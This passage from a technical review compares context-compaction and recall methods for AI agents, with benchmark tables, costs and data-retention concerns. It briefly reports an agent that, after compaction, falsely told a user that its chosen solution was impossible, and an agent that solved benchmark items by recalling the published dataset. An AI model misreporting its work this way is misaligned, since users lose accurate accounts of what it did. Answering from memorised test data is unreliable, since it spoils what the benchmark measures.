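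A saved record can be incomplete. *Wait...what was I doing?* describes an agent that had chosen a solution but recorded the choice only in its private reasoning. After compaction, it built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original solution was impossible. The researchers replayed the session from just before the compaction, 35 times with each of three methods. One method, pi-vcc, had a recall tool, but that tool could not retrieve the reasoning that contained the decision.

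The best method kept the agent on its original course about twice as often as the other two. It keeps all the user's messages and the agent's visible replies word for word, tells the agent what is missing, and lets it search the reasoning. Even without access to the reasoning, the method did significantly better than the others, so much of the benefit came from text that the agent never had to fetch. Removing the explanation of what was missing had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. The researchers designed the method themselves and the main experiment covers a single case, so the result is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

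In LCM, a sub-agent reads the original messages, and the main agent receives only the sub-agent's account of them. If the main agent asks for "the refund period", the sub-agent can correctly report 30 days and leave out the exception again.

The fetched text has to fit in the context. One sentence always will, but a 300-page contract may not, and then the model has to read it in parts. When the context is over its limit, VISTA switches off the agent's ordinary tools until the agent has archived or deleted something. Fetched text also becomes part of the history, so the next compaction can drop it again.

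Methods that store KV-cache entries have a further problem. The entries encode each token's position in the text, so software cannot simply put them back in a different place (*KVMem*, 2026).

### Coding agents rarely use a recall tool

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, tested whether a recall tool helps in practice. A harness is the software around the model that runs its commands and manages its context. The researchers built one harness and changed only how it handled a growing history. They tested Mistral Medium 3.5 and three sizes of Nemotron-3 on the software problems in SWE-bench Verified and 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1.

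The table shows the average over the four models on SWE-bench Verified, with the share of problems solved and the cost per problem.

| Strategy | 32,000-token window | 128,000-token window |
|---|---|---|
| No management (the run ends when the window is full) | 10.0% ($0.31) | 48.1% ($1.42) |
| Remove old tool outputs | 44.9% ($1.29) | 50.8% ($1.55) |
| Remove them, with a recall tool | 45.7% ($1.32) | 51.4% ($1.55) |
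| Summarise | 46.3% ($1.02) | 50.0% ($1.57) |
| Remove with recall, then summarise if necessary | 45.7% ($0.94) | 50.9% ($1.48) |

Any form of context management made a large difference in the small window, mostly because it stopped runs from ending early. The choice of method hardly affected success. Across both benchmarks and four window sizes, the recall tool raised the success rate in 15 comparisons, lowered it in 14 and made no difference in 3. On average, the rate fell by 0.36 points.

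The models seldom called the tool, and in 36 of the 64 settings that offered it, they never did. They averaged 0.54 calls per task in the smallest window and 0.007 in the largest. The smallest model, Nemotron-3 30B, made almost all of the calls. When it used the tool most, at 4.3 calls per task, its success rate was 3.4 points lower than without the tool.

The agents rarely used recall, and not realizing that something was missing can't fully explain this, because the software left a short stub wherever it removed an output. It was probably easier for them to open the file or run the command again. Saving the full history to a file also brought no gain in Salle and colleagues' coding runs. Fan and colleagues did not test the strongest commercial models, but of those they tested, the larger models used recall even less.

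Results were similar on LOCA-Bench, where agents collect data from simulated apps. Lin and colleagues compared an agent that summarises its history with one that can recall the removed text, both running on Qwen3.8-Max. With 128,000 tokens of data in the environment, the summarising agent completed 86.7% of the tasks and the recalling agent completed 88.0%. With 256,000 tokens, they completed 65.3% and 66.7% respectively. Each difference is one task in 75.

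Scroll did far better on the longer version, scoring 86.7%, but an agent that kept its tool results in Python variables and had no event log reached 85.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from keeping bulky data out of the context.

### Where recall does help

Recall matters more when the answer is only in the stored history. BEAM tests this with questions about past conversations totalling about 10 million tokens. Scroll scored 73.1 out of 100, and 71.3 without its headlines, when the model could find old events only by keyword. When Lin and colleagues instead had a model summarise the conversations as they came in and threw away the originals, the score fell to 19.9, and was close to zero on questions that needed exact values.

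The original text was less useful for questions about the overall picture. Scroll scored 70.5 on requests to summarise long stretches of history, compared with 91.9 for Exabase M-1, a memory system that scored lower overall. Lin and colleagues suggest that systems which write digests in advance already have the overview, whereas Scroll has to rebuild it from individual events. The two systems used different models, so the comparison is only indicative.

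Xu and colleagues give a mathematical reason for keeping the original. Suppose a history has N independent blocks of k bits each, the context holds B bits, and a question asks the model to reproduce one block, chosen at random after compression. If the model cannot retrieve the original, its chance of success is at most B/(Nk) + 1/k. For 100 blocks of 100 bits and a context of 1,000 bits, that is 11%. If it can retrieve the original, success is certain as long as the question, the handles and one block fit in the context. The space limits that Tirmazi and colleagues proved for summaries do not apply to text stored outside the context. But this guarantee assumes that the agent always fetches the right block, and in practice it does not.

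In the VISTA experiments, the benefit of keeping the original within reach depended on what the agent could see. With the dashboard, VISTA solved 38 of the 75 LOCA-Bench tasks using Gemini 3 Flash. The agent archived blocks 69 times and read them back 105 times. Without the dashboard, it solved 28 tasks, archiving 255 times and reading back only 57 times. Agents that cannot see how large each block is tend to archive the wrong ones. When the researchers asked four models to estimate the total size of their own context, the typical error was 43% to 84%.

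Disabling only VISTA's recovery of archived text reduced its success rate on LOCA-Bench from 50.7% to 45.3%, a difference of four tasks. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions, success fell from 58.0% to 43.3%. That test used a context window of about 12,000 tokens, deliberately too small to hold early evidence, so the benefit would be smaller in an ordinary window. Recovery explains only part of VISTA's advantage. In 16 tasks, the agent archived at least one block and VISTA succeeded where the baseline failed, but the agent later recovered archived text in only 8 of them.

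### Tasks that need nearly every line

Search tools can't help much when the answer depends on the whole text. In OOLONG, a model receives thousands of short questions and must count, for example, how many are about an entity, so it has to classify nearly every line. OOLONG-Pairs requires it to consider nearly every pair of lines.

Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of handling such inputs with GPT-5. In the table, "prompt in a file" means the coding agent OpenCode could open the text as a file.

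| Method | Questions about code | Research over 1,000 documents | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summaries | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Prompt in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, code only | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive model that can call other models | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

The full prompt scored zero on the research questions because 6 to 11 million tokens do not fit in GPT-5's context window. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, wrote the summaries, so summarization may look worse here than it is.

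Leaving the text in a file worked as well as the recursive model for finding a few facts in a large collection. The recursive model did better on the two OOLONG tasks, where code alone was not enough, by sending every slice of the text to a model and adding up the results. If it could not call other models, it used keyword rules to classify the lines and scored below the ordinary model on OOLONG. The full method works because models read all of the text, so it saves room in the main context but does not reduce the amount of reading.

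LCM does the same with a ready-made tool. The agent makes one call, and the software sends each line to a small model, 16 at a time, checks the format of each reply and retries the failures. Using Claude Opus 4.6, with Claude Haiku 4.5 for the small jobs, Volt averaged 74.8 on OOLONG and Claude Code averaged 70.3. Opus 4.6 alone averaged 45.6. Claude Code was slightly ahead on inputs of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. Volt led at every longer length, and its largest lead was 12.6 points at 512,000 tokens.

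Those averages leave out tasks that a model solved from memory. In one, Claude Code wrote that it had matched all 3,182 questions to the published dataset and so knew the exact count. With such tasks included, the scores were 74.3 and 72.0. Ehrlich and Blackman, whose company makes Volt, credit the lead to the line-by-line tool. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about whether an agent will use the database to recover a detail that a summary dropped.

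Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated part of the recursive experiments with two other models and found that the method can also make a model less accurate and slower. Reading the text directly, DeepSeek v3.2 found a planted phrase every time, in 3.6 seconds on average. As a recursive model, it found the phrase 85% of the time and took 89.3 seconds. When the models it called could make further calls, it succeeded 70% of the time and took 344.5 seconds. In one of those runs, the model was asked about "magic numbers" planted in the text and answered with the magic numbers of nuclear physics.

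With recursion, Kimi K2's score on OOLONG fell from 86.6% to 60.0%, because it already handled the full text well. DeepSeek's rose from 0% to 42.1%, but part of this gain may come from formatting. In an early run that scored zero, the model found the answers but wrote them as long explanations, which the scorer rejected. Each score comes from a single run on 20 questions, but the results suggest that recursion is a poor choice for simple look-ups and for models that can already handle the length.

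### Cost, delay and stored text

Fetching text takes extra model calls. Liu's system averaged 1.6 calls per question, and each recall added one to three seconds. LCM adds no overhead while the context is below its first threshold. After that, a compaction takes about 25 seconds in the background, and the user waits only if the context reaches a second, hard limit before the compaction finishes.

The total cost can still be lower. VISTA cost $0.93 per LOCA-Bench task, compared with $1.26 for an agent that kept adding to its history and $1.05 for Claude Code. Scroll read a median of 105,000 tokens per BEAM question, about 1% of the history. At $10 per million tokens, that costs $1.05. Reading all 10 million tokens would cost $100, and they would not fit in any of the context windows described so far.

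The cost of recursive models is less predictable. On OOLONG, the recursive GPT-5 cost an average of $0.43 per task, three times as much as the direct call. Zhang and colleagues report that the median recursive run was cheaper than the median direct call, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer raised the average. They leave safeguards against runaway calls to future work.

A permanent record also keeps information that someone may want deleted. If a customer types her card number into a chat, an ordinary summary will probably drop it, but LCM's database and Scroll's log keep it word for word. Scroll's log also spans sessions, so code written in one conversation can search earlier ones. Lin and colleagues let that code read the log but not change it, and they restrict it to the files, networks and tools that the developer has allowed. The card number stays in the log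 despite these limits.

VISTA lets the agent permanently delete a block, which brings back the risk of losing information it needs. RAMPART removes text from the context before the next call, so a user cannot trick the model into revealing it, but any stored copy remains. A shop that must erase a customer's details on request would need to delete them from the log and from every summary and bookmark that repeats them.
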